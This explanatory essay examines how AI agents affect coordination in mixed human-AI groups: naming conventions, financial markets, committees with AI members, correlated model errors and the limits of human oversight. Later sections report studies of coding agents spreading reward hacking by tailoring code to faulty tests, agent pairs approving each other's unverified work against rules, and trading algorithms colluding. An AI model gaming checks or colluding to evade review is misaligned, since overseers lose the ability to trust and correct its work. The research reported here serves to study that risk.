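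The people, who weren't insisting on any particular convention, mostly compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, and shortened their descriptions from 20 words to six. The agents relied much more on geometry and kept using more than 50 words. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to write short descriptions based on analogies, mixed pairs became somewhat more accurate but still did clearly worse than pairs of people. So differences in style don't fully explain the difficulty, which may lie in how people and models interpret the figures.

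Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups of 24 members who met in random pairs for 40 rounds and tried to describe the same abstract figure in similar words. The agents used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can interpret images. Participants knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were. Chen and colleagues measured agreement by how similar the final descriptions were, with 1 meaning identical.

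| AI agents among 24 | AI share | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.59 |
| 18 | 75% | 0.73 |

Three agents adapted to the people and, if anything, helped them agree. With eight or 12 agents, neither side fully adapted to the other, and the groups agreed less. With 18 agents, the group agreed again, but on the kind of words the agents favored. People in mostly human groups used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 agents ended up with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

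The six people in that last group made up 25% of it, the share that was enough in Centola's experiment. But no convention existed when they started, and nobody had told them to stick to one description. They moved much further towards the agents' language than the agents moved towards theirs. People can also yield to AI majorities in deliberation. The six also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did, so conforming didn't mean they were persuaded.

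Chen and colleagues ran only one group at each AI share, so the exact pattern is uncertain. When they repeated the test with eight agents based on a smaller model, agreement was 0.73 instead of 0.53, apparently because those agents were less consistent from round to round. No group was made up entirely of agents, so the experiment can't show how much the people reduced agreement among the agents.

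When asked afterwards about particular exchanges, participants were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI agent had written it. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents, though that result is based on six people. Labels may matter less in other settings. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and one programmed agent contributed to a common fund. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the label on the fourth member did not.

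### When AI agents are the committed minority

Programs are well suited to the role Centola's confederates played because they can all start promoting the same word at once and continue even when they lose money. If people respond to such agents as they did to the confederates, a quarter of the accounts in an online group might be enough to change its conventions, particularly if members can't tell which accounts are automated.

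But persistence alone may not win people over. In another group with eight agents and 16 people, Chen and colleagues told the agents to keep their own wording as much as possible. Final agreement was about 10% lower than with ordinary agents, though the persistent agents had more influence on the ideas in the descriptions, relative to their influence on the wording. Agents told to imitate their partners had less relative influence on ideas, and agreement didn't change significantly. These groups were still forming a convention, so the test doesn't show how many persistent agents it would take to overturn one.

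A minority of programs can also help people coordinate without promoting a particular choice. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, gave groups of 20 a task in which each member had to choose one of three colours, different from their neighbours' colours. Members could see only their neighbours' choices. Groups often got stuck because no single person could remove a remaining clash by changing colour, and someone had to make things temporarily worse to solve it.

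In some groups, three simple bots replaced three people. The bots usually chose the colour that caused the fewest clashes, but some picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. Bots with 10% randomness in the best-connected positions cut the median time to a solution from 232 seconds to 103. They also changed how people played with one another, which reduced deadlocks elsewhere in the network. Bots with no randomness, or with 30%, made no significant difference, and neither did bots in other positions.

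Shirado and Christakis also tried three central members whose colours never changed, chosen in advance to fit a complete solution. These members helped about as much as the slightly random bots, but setting them up required knowledge of the whole network. This suggests that stubborn members can be useful if their choices are right, though a little randomness can help without anyone knowing the answer. In a further experiment, the random bots worked about as well when people knew they were playing with bots.

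## Financial trading, where people may be present but too slow

People who act more slowly than AI agents have disproportionately little influence on a convention, and the difference in speed is extreme in financial markets. *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018) cites estimates that automated systems start between 30% and 70% of trades in the main US and European share markets. That leaves many people in those markets, but they can disrupt coordination among the algorithms only if they act before it ends.

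### How a continuous double auction works

The world's major financial exchanges are continuous double auctions. At any moment, a buyer can post a bid (an offer to buy at a stated price) and a seller can post an ask (an offer to sell). The exchange lists these offers in an order book, and a trade happens when another trader accepts one. Traders don't know whether the other side is a person or a program.

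Suppose the highest bid is 98 and the lowest ask is 102. A person who wants one share can pay 102 immediately, or post a bid of 99 and hope that a seller accepts it. Either choice briefly changes the prices available to everyone else. In the pricing theory of Collina and colleagues, a seller who undercut the others served the whole market, but here a trader who offers one share at a low price sells only that share. A person also cannot reserve an offer while thinking about it. If an algorithm accepts the ask of 102 first, the person has to pay the next seller's price.

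Algorithms can get stuck in such a market without colluding. An algorithm called Kaplan's Sniper, which won an early trading contest, waits until other traders have brought the bids and asks close together and then takes the best offer. According to *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a review for the UK government, nothing happens in a market of only Snipers until shortly before it closes, because each waits for the others. A person who posted prices would get trading started, but so would an algorithm that didn't wait.

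### Do people improve prices or disturb them?

In the standard laboratory market, the experimenter gives each buyer a maximum price and each seller a minimum price, and traders keep the difference between their limit and the price at which they trade. At the equilibrium price, buyers want as many units as sellers offer. Groups of people and groups of algorithms both usually find this price, although no trader knows the others' limits. This coordination is useful, so disrupting it would be a loss.

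Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001) ran the first such markets with both human and algorithmic traders, described in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*. Six people traded with six algorithms, half of them buyers and half sellers. Trading far from the equilibrium price persisted, which surprised the researchers. A survey by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, reports that prices converged more slowly than in all-human or all-algorithm markets, and that people earned about 20% less than the algorithms.

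Mixing the two doesn't always have this effect. Bao and colleagues describe later experiments by Gjerstad in which mixed markets usually achieved more than 99.5% of the possible gains from trade. In another experiment in the survey, by Feldman and Friedman, people tended to destabilise small markets of five people and five algorithms, but neither stabilised nor destabilised markets of 30 traders in which one or five were people. The larger markets also had a higher proportion of algorithms, so it isn't clear whether size or proportion made the difference.

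How the algorithms trade may matter more than how many there are. Many experiments use an asset that pays dividends for a fixed number of rounds, so traders can work out its value. Groups of people still tend to bid the price far above that value before the price crashes. When Akiyama and others put one person in a market with five algorithms that traded only at the true value, and told the person so, no bubbles formed.

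*Emotions in hybrid financial markets* (Cominelli, Rho and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite with algorithms that behaved like inexperienced traders. Each market had eight traders, and the mixed ones included two algorithms that always offered to buy and sell. The study measured bubbles by the average gap between price and value, as a percentage of value. For the more speculative of two stocks, this gap was 95 percentage points larger with four people and four algorithms than with eight people, and 160 points larger with one person and seven algorithms. The experiment had only three all-human markets, so these figures are rough. People kept prices closer to value here, but mainly by taking the place of programs that traded badly.

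### Expecting an algorithm

Algorithms can also change prices by changing what people do. In *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015) separated this effect from the algorithms' own trading by comparing markets that contained no algorithms. The participants were 216 men, mostly students, who traded in groups of six. The asset they traded lasted 15 rounds and paid an average dividend of 24 per round, so its value began at 360 and fell by 24 each round.

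Farjam and Kirchkamp told one set of 12 groups that all the traders were people. They told another set that an algorithm might be taking part, although none was. The announcement was truthful because a third set did include an algorithm. Everyone also saw the same word cloud summarising how earlier participants had expected a trading algorithm to behave.

Bubbles were smaller when people thought an algorithm might be present. Farjam and Kirchkamp put the odds in favour of this effect at 20,000 to 1. The evidence that prices also jumped less from one trade to the next was much weaker, at about 7 to 1. One explanation is that people overpay for an asset when they hope to sell it to someone more foolish, and they don't expect a program to be that buyer. They may also get less excited when trading with machines.

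Other experiments don't consistently support the result. Bao and colleagues describe one in which announcing an algorithm helped prices, one in which it made no difference, and one in which it raised people's first price forecasts without bringing prices closer to value. If the effect is real, it complicates any comparison between mixed and all-human markets, because people behave differently in the two.

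### Robots that react in a tenth of a second

Cartlidge and Cliff tested the effect of robot speed directly. Each of their markets had six people and six trading robots and lasted ten minutes. After every action, a robot paused for 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 seconds, unless a new trade or a new assignment ended the pause early. The same 24 people, in groups of six, took part in 24 markets, 23 of which produced usable results.

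If speed made no difference, about half of all trades would be between two people or two robots, and the rest would be between a person and a robot. The markets with 1-second and 10-second robots matched this split. With 0.1-second robots, significantly more than half of trades were between traders of the same kind (p < 0.0005). Nobody could choose a partner, so the robots must have been reaching each other's offers before people did.

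People can make up half of the traders but make few of the decisions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of the six people makes a decision every two seconds, or three a second in total. Six robots that wake every 10 seconds make 0.6 decisions a second, so people make 83% of the decisions. Six robots that wake every 0.1 seconds make 60 decisions a second, and the people's share falls to 5%. In the two seconds between one person's decisions, each robot can act 20 times. An episode in which robots react to one another can start and finish within that time, with almost no effect from the people.

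However, a person's earlier decisions can still affect the market, because an offer stays in the order book until somebody accepts it or the person withdraws it. A large standing bid could stop a fall in prices while its owner isn't watching. But the bid's price doesn't change when news arrives, so fast algorithms can also take advantage of it once that price is out of date.

Separation did not make prices worse in these markets. At every robot speed, traders captured about 98% of the available profit, and prices ended up within about 1% of equilibrium. Cartlidge and Cliff also found that separation increased gradually with robot speed instead of appearing suddenly at human reaction time, but they consider the result tentative until others replicate it.

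An earlier set of seven markets seemed to show that fast robots did harm. People captured 96% of their available profit with 10-second robots but only 91% with 0.1-second robots, while the robots did about equally well at both speeds. Cartlidge and Cliff later discovered that a faulty rule had made the robots accept bad prices. They suggest that when a fast robot accepted a bad price, another robot usually gained, so the robots' gains and losses cancelled out while people were left trading in a market with worse prices.

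The fault makes the earlier experiment poor evidence that speed alone is harmful, but it raises the possibility that people correct machines' mistakes only when they can keep up. Cartlidge and Cliff describe a pilot study that supports this, in which robots could make offers at a loss. Prices still reached equilibrium when the robots acted every 10 seconds, but not when they acted every 0.1 seconds. If this holds more generally, people would have more influence when AI agents are slower. An LLM agent that reasons for several seconds before each order may be slow enough that people can compete with it, unless it hands the trading to a faster program.

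### Crashes in real markets

Real share prices sometimes move too quickly for people to respond. Johnson and others (2013), whose work Cartlidge and Cliff discuss, searched five years of US share prices for sudden crashes and spikes, which they defined as at least ten consecutive price changes in one direction that moved the price by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 of these events, or more than ten a day. Most were too brief and reversed too quickly for news to be a likely cause. Johnson and others argue that on timescales shorter than human reaction time, markets enter a different state in which algorithms trade only with each other.

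The price records fit that explanation but don't prove it, because they show how fast prices moved, not who was trading or why. A single large order can use up one offer after another and produce ten price changes in a row without any chain of reactions among algorithms. Cartlidge and Cliff's laboratory markets could not settle the question, because their fixed roles and price limits made such crashes impossible.

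The best-known crash, on 6 May 2010, was slower. By Cartlidge and Cliff's account, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 7% in five minutes and recovered most of the loss over the next 20. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent. The official inquiry by the US securities and futures regulators traced the start of this "flash crash" to one investment firm's program for selling share-index futures, contracts on the future level of the market. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within seconds or less, then passed contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Futures prices began to recover after the exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds.

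Accounts differ on how much the fast algorithms were to blame. Bao and colleagues say that high-frequency trading triggered the crash, citing Kirilenko and others. But Kirilenko and others found that these traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell, which suggests that they worsened a fall that had already begun. US prosecutors later blamed part of the crash on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders without intending to complete them.

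The flash crash is mixed evidence about the effect of human speed. Fast traders finished exchanging contracts too quickly for a person to interrupt. But five minutes is long enough to place an order, so slow reactions can't be the only reason people didn't stop the fall. They may have been afraid to buy, or unsure whether the prices were real.

In August 2012, new software at Knight Capital, a large US share trader, made 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. Cartlidge and Cliff think the market might have absorbed the error if the software had been slower. That may be right, but 45 minutes was enough time for somebody at the firm to switch the software off. People who have time to react still have to recognise the problem and know what to do.

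### Traders that learn to hold back

Algorithms in financial markets could also collude for long periods without causing a crash that would draw attention. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated this with Q-learning algorithms that trade on private information. Each period has a new asset, and the algorithms are given its true value $v$, while everyone else knows only the average value $\bar v$. When $v$ is above $\bar v$, an algorithm can profit by buying the asset, but buying pushes the price up towards $v$ and reduces the profit. Algorithms that collude therefore buy less than they would under competition.

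The market also has three other kinds of participant. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Investors whom Dou and colleagues call information-insensitive buy when the price is below $\bar v$ and sell when it is above. A market maker sets the price, trying to keep it close to the asset's true value and to avoid holding a large stock of the asset.

The incentives are easiest to see with two algorithms and many information-insensitive investors. The price is then approximately

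$$p = \bar v + \frac{x_1 + x_2 + u}{\xi},$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the algorithms' orders, $u$ is the noise traders' order, and $\xi$ measures how strongly the information-insensitive investors respond to price. Let $d = v - \bar v$. The first algorithm's average profit is

$$x_1\left(d - \frac{x_1+x_2}{\xi}\right).$$

Under competition, each algorithm orders $\xi d/3$ and earns $\xi d^2/9$. If they act as a cartel, each orders $\xi d/4$ and earns $\xi d^2/8$, which is 12.5% more. The price then moves halfway from $\bar v$ to $v$, compared with two thirds of the way under competition. An algorithm that leaves the cartel does best by ordering $3\xi d/8$, which raises its profit by another 12.5% and cuts its partner's by 25%.

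Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each market. With many information-insensitive investors and little noise, the algorithms earned about 10% more than under competition, which was roughly three quarters of the extra profit a cartel would make. They achieved this by punishing each other. They did not react when the researchers disturbed the price slightly, but after a larger disturbance they all traded aggressively in the next period and somewhat aggressively in the one after. When the algorithms could no longer see the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

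With a lot of noise, the algorithms still earned more than under competition, but without punishing one another. A large order does badly if the noise traders happen to be buying at the same time. The algorithm then gives that order a low value and rarely tries it again, so the value is rarely corrected. If luck makes a large order look too good, the algorithm repeats it and soon corrects the mistake. Over time, the algorithms all become too cautious, which benefits them all. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

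Whether either result counts as collusion is disputed. Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its outcomes, and they acknowledge that Calvano and colleagues might not count the version without punishment. Both results affect other traders in much the same way, making prices less informative about true values and trading more costly.

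### Less-informed traders can feed the collusion

In this model, ordinary investors mostly help the algorithms collude. Much of the profit comes from the information-insensitive investors, because they sell when the price rises above average even if the asset is worth still more. In the simplified market without noise, they lose 12.5% more to a cartel than to competing algorithms.

They also make it easier for the algorithms to monitor each other. When there are few such investors, the market maker concentrates on working out the true value from the orders it receives. The algorithms then have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and they can tell little from the price about whether one of them has ordered too much. Punishment stops working, but excessive caution keeps profits above the competitive level.

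Noise traders have a less consistent effect. A little more noise weakens collusion based on punishment, because the algorithms can't tell a rival's large order from a random one. Beyond a certain point, more noise makes the algorithms more cautious and raises their profits again. Irregular behaviour can therefore raise the profits of algorithms that draw the wrong lessons from bad luck, even though it made restraint harder to sustain in the simple two-seller market.

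These less-informed traders are fixed formulas, not people, and they never learn or stop trading. Dou and colleagues compare them to pension funds and to retail investors who follow price charts. Real investors might stop trading after enough losses, which would reduce the profit available to the algorithms.

A closer equivalent of the manual seller would be a person who has the same information as the algorithms and uses it fully. If such a person replaced one of two colluding algorithms and the other kept to its cartel order, the price would move five eighths of the way to the true value instead of half, close to the two thirds expected under competition. In the noisy markets, the algorithms didn't respond when the researchers made one of them trade more aggressively for a single period, so the person might not face retaliation for some time. In the quieter markets, the other algorithm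 would retaliate by trading aggressively too, which would also bring the price closer to the true value. But Dou and colleagues have in mind funds that trade over ever shorter periods, and a person with the right information may be unable to place an order before the period ends.

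## Committees and chains of approval with human members

A committee vote waits for every member, so AI members can't finish before the people respond. Speed matters less than it does in trading, but people can still lose most of their influence if the AI members vote alike. Organisations also use chains of approval, in which one member's work needs another's consent before it goes ahead. One careful person can stop a chain, but only if they check the piece of work that should be stopped.

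### A committee with nine seats

Suppose a committee of nine chooses between two options by simple majority. The AI members run on the same model and always vote alike. Each human member is equally likely to choose either option, whatever the others do. If AI agents hold $a$ seats, they need support from at least $5-a$ of the $9-a$ people. For $a$ up to 4, they therefore get their way with probability

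$$P(a) = \frac{1}{2^{9-a}} \sum_{j=5-a}^{9-a} \binom{9-a}{j}.$$

With three AI members, for example, the six people can vote in 64 equally likely ways. Fewer than two people side with the AI members in seven of these, so the AI members win in the other 57, or 89%. The table also gives the results if each person is 70% likely to oppose the AI members, and if all the people vote together and are equally likely to choose either option.

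| AI seats | People split evenly and independently | Each person 70% likely to oppose | People all vote together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 19% | 50% |
| 2 | 77% | 35% | 50% |
| 3 | 89% | 58% | 50% |
| 4 | 97% | 83% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When each person is equally likely to vote either way, a lone AI member is on the winning side 64% of the time. So is any human member, because each member's own vote makes their side slightly more likely to win. With more AI members, their rate rises above 64% only because they vote alike. Four AI members are still outnumbered by five people, but they lose only if all five people vote against them, which happens one time in 32. The chance that a given person's vote decides the outcome falls from 27% on an all-human committee to 16% with three AI members and 6% with four.

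AI members can help pass an option even when most of the human members oppose it. If each person is 70% likely to oppose an option, it would win only 10% of the time without AI members, but 58% of the time with three AI members voting for it.

People who vote together keep their influence until AI members hold five seats, and then lose all of it at once. On the two roads, people could offset the agents without agreeing to act together, because they saw which road was faster. Committee members who vote once, without knowing how the others will vote, have to agree beforehand. They do have an advantage over people who object to a convention, because the voting rule fixes the number of votes they need, whereas the critical mass for changing a convention depends on the agents' memories and biases.

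A committee is also less accurate when its AI members vote alike. Suppose a question has a right answer, and every member, human or AI, finds it 70% of the time. Nine independent members deciding by majority vote are right 90% of the time. If three of the nine are AIs that always vote alike, this falls to 82%. With four such AIs it falls to 75%, and with five to 70%, no better than a single member. The 90% figure is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that its members are independent and each is right more often than not. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies the theorem to panels of AI systems.

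### How similar are different models?

Different models often make the same mistakes, though copies of one model are the extreme case. A committee's AI members can therefore share errors even if each seat goes to a different company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, which mostly answered questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

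Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. If that pattern continues, the errors of AI committee members will become more alike as models improve.

These shared errors limit how accurate a vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model had the right answer on 98% of questions, but it was often outnumbered.

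Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel the same size as the example committee. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli measured how strongly their errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means that two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err on the same questions. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

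$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

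Other estimates vary with the task and the measure. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two votes when each answer was scored as right or wrong. Measures that compared the judges' answers with the full range of human answers gave estimates between 2.3 and 6.5.

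People also share mistakes, but apparently fewer than models do. Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kinds of question. The estimate is rough because it uses ten answers drawn at random from a pool of 100 people's answers, and the majority of those same 100 people defined the right answer. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

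None of these panels had a human member, although people often supplied the reference answers. Li and colleagues found that replacing at most two strong models with weaker but less similar ones made panels of five or seven models more varied and slightly more accurate. A person who is right less often than the models might help in the same way. But nine AI judges that provide only two votes' worth of evidence still cast nine votes, so they can easily outvote a person who disagrees.

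A lack of disagreement can also be a warning sign. Sasahara and colleagues show that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, they will split with at least two on each side in 61% of cases. A panel that splits much less often than its members' accuracy implies may be making shared errors, unless most of its questions are easy. This result is theoretical and involved no participants.

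### People who follow the AI members

People can break up a bloc of AI votes only if they don't adopt its opinion first. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how 348 people responded to AI advisers. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind, such as whether somebody earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would want a second date. For each one, they answered, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, slightly more often than people were on their own.

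The table shows how often people with three advisers gave up a correct answer when the advisers were wrong.

| Prediction | Two of three advisers wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 40% | 79% |
| Reoffending | 25% | 58% |
| Second date | 35% | 68% |

Following the advisers was often sensible, since they were usually right when they all agreed. In two of the three tasks, people were also more accurate with three advisers than with one. But people who defer to a unanimous panel provide the least protection when all its members make the same mistake.

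A single dissenter made people less likely to go along with the majority. With five advisers, people who disagreed with the majority about reoffending switched to its answer 67% of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 38% of the time when one dissented. The dissenter was always an AI adviser. If a human dissenter has the same effect, the first person on a committee to object might make it easier for others to object, and so influence the decision by more than their own vote.

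In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) found a similar pattern when 127 people chatted with three agents based on GPT-4o. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when only one did. Effects were smaller and less consistent on questions of value. Some people suspected coordinated pressure when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, and became more convinced of their original view.

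Agents can also influence a group by supplying its wording. In Chen and colleagues' description game, agents made up a third of one group but contributed 61% of the words in its final descriptions. AI members of a committee could have a similar influence if they draft the proposals, though a vote count wouldn't show it.

### Asking the same model

AI agents can control a committee without holding any seats. Suppose all nine members are people, but each asks the same model before voting. Each member adopts the model's answer half the time and otherwise chooses between the two options at random. Each person then votes with the model 75% of the time, and the model's choice wins 95% of the time. That is more often than if three of the nine members were AI agents voting together and the other six were people who decided independently.

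When several people ask the same model, the answers they get seem to confirm one another but come from a single source. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) makes the same point about AI agents, noting that developers can easily set up many agents with the same data, so the number of agents that hold an opinion is not evidence of its accuracy. Consulting different models would help only somewhat, because they often make the same mistakes.

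A person's judgement is more useful if they record it before seeing the model's. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) analyses a procedure based on this. One person and an AI system decide separately. If they agree, their decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The procedure is at least as accurate as a majority vote of people, provided that the AI system is as accurate as they are. If all three are independent and right 70% of the time, the procedure is right 78% of the time and needs 1.42 people per case on average. It can't catch a mistake shared by the first person and the AI system, because the second person decides only when those two disagree.

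### How cheating spreads among agents

In a chain of approval, members see one another's work, and bad practices can spread even when the reviewer rejects them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents and no human participants. The agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests, and Vaid counted agents that did so as cheating.

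When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. But when a shared record showed that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. They could see from the record that the method worked and infer that it was allowed. Nobody told them to copy it, and they gained nothing from matching a teammate, so this differs from both collusion and a convention.

Rejecting the cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could read it. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat there, 59 (34%) cheated themselves.

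Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of that gap may arise because some problems are more tempting than others, which would increase cheating by agents and their neighbours alike. The experiments that controlled what each agent saw are better evidence that seeing others cheat causes more cheating.

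Another 64 agents in each network, a quarter of the total, always submitted honest work. When they said nothing, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, that share reached only 12%. If people took the place of these honest agents, following the rules themselves might do little to limit cheating by others unless they also spoke up.

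Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. In a separate experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted. If a person reviews work only after it has passed an automatic check, they may be too late to stop others from copying a cheat.

The results depended on the model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The cheating in Vaid's networks stopped when the agents moved on to a second problem, where all of them followed the rule.

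### Replacing one of two approvers

An organisation that finds two agents approving each other's work too easily might replace one of them. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether this works, again with no human participants. Two agents each checked a piece of code and then decided whether to approve the other's check. The rules allowed approval only after reading the complete record of the other agent's work, but the agents could exchange only short messages, which were never long enough to hold the record. They were therefore supposed to reject everything, although approving usually earned a higher reward.

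For each of three models, Cahyono took 15 pairs of agents that had started approving each other's work and changed one condition at a time. The approved work was unverified, though not necessarily faulty.

| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair told that rewards have stopped: both approve | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| One agent replaced, rewards stopped: remaining agent approves | 73% | 99% | 56% |
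| One agent replaced, rewards stopped: newcomer approves | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, rewards continue: joint approval returns | 50% | 100% | 87% |
| Both agents replaced, rewards continue: joint approval returns | 13% | 100% | 27% |

(Joint approval counted as having returned if both agents approved in at least two of the next five rounds.)

The agents kept approving after the reward stopped. Replacing one of them then ended joint approval because the newcomer always refused, but its partner usually kept approving. If the reward continued, most newcomers soon learned to approve too, and with two of the three models they did so sooner beside an experienced partner than two new agents would have. Joint approval still returned in 69 of the 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different company.

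Cahyono's agents had learned that a summary was good enough, whoever sent it, whereas the Q-learning algorithms of Eschenbaum and colleagues had learned a routine for one particular partner. Deleting both agents' memories ended the approvals if the reward had stopped.

Fixing the original problem worked best. Once the agents could send complete records, they approved deliberately faulty work in only two of 135 cases. Their earlier approvals look more like an adaptation to a rule that nobody could follow than a conspiracy, although the approvals continued after the reason for them had gone.

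A person in the newcomer's place could block unverified work by refusing to approve it if the rules required both approvals. Under such a rule, one person is enough, however many AI agents are in the chain. But the person might give in, especially if their employer rewards them for approving work quickly. Cahyono's newcomers held out only when there was no reward for approving.

The power to overrule can also do harm. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested AI agents that reviewed other agents' decisions, with no people involved, and found that reviewers could replace right decisions with wrong ones. Giving reviewers an explicit list of possible actions stopped this for one of the two models tested, but that model also failed to make some useful corrections. A human reviewer could face the same trade-off.

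### How much people can review

Agents can produce far more work than people can read, so many organisations would have people check only a sample. That may be enough to find a common fault, but a pattern across several actions is harder to see. Suppose 20 actions are linked, for example because 20 agents have copied the same improper shortcut. Any one of them looks like an isolated mistake, and a reviewer has to see at least two to suspect a connection. If the reviewer checks a random share $r$ of all actions, the probability of seeing two or more is

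$$1-(1-r)^{20}-20\,r\,(1-r)^{19}.$$

| Share of actions reviewed | Reviewer sees at least one of the 20 | Reviewer sees two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 93% |
| 10% | 88% | 61% |
| 5% | 64% | 26% |
| 2% | 33% | 6% |

A person who can check 100 actions a day reviews 10% of them if the agents take 1,000, but 2% if they take 5,000. That increase lowers the person's chance of noticing the pattern from 61% to 6%.

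Dividing the review among several people can also hide the pattern. If five people each review a different 2% of actions, they cover 10% between them, but the chance that at least one of them sees two linked actions is only 27%. They would have to compare notes to bring that chance back to 61%.

How carefully reviewers examine the sample also matters. Someone who reviews 10% of actions but recognises only half of the problems they see catches no more than a perfect reviewer of 5%. Better selection can make up for some of this. Software that groups similar actions, or sends unusual ones to a person, could make linked cases much easier to find than in a random sample. However, if the software runs on the same model as the agents, it may miss the same problems they do.

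### Does required human oversight work?

Many laws and company policies require a person to oversee automated decisions, but that person's approval can become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, when a single AI adviser wrongly disagreed with people's correct answers, they abandoned those answers 51% of the time on questions about income, 44% on second dates and 27% on reoffending. They may have been more careful about reoffending because the researchers reminded them that such predictions have serious consequences.

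People don't always defer to machines. For example, sellers often overrode good pricing advice. An overseer has to reject the wrong outputs and accept the right ones, which is harder than trusting or distrusting a machine in general.

A human reviewer who reads an agent's reasons before approving its work may feel better informed without catching more mistakes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People who saw explanations did no better than people who saw only how confident the system was.

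*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Green also argues that these policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and shift responsibility for them to the overseers. He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt it. The evidence on automation bias supports testing oversight before adoption, but it doesn't show that removing the overseers would be better, since even a person who misses most errors can catch some that no one else would.

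Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The requirement was originally due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

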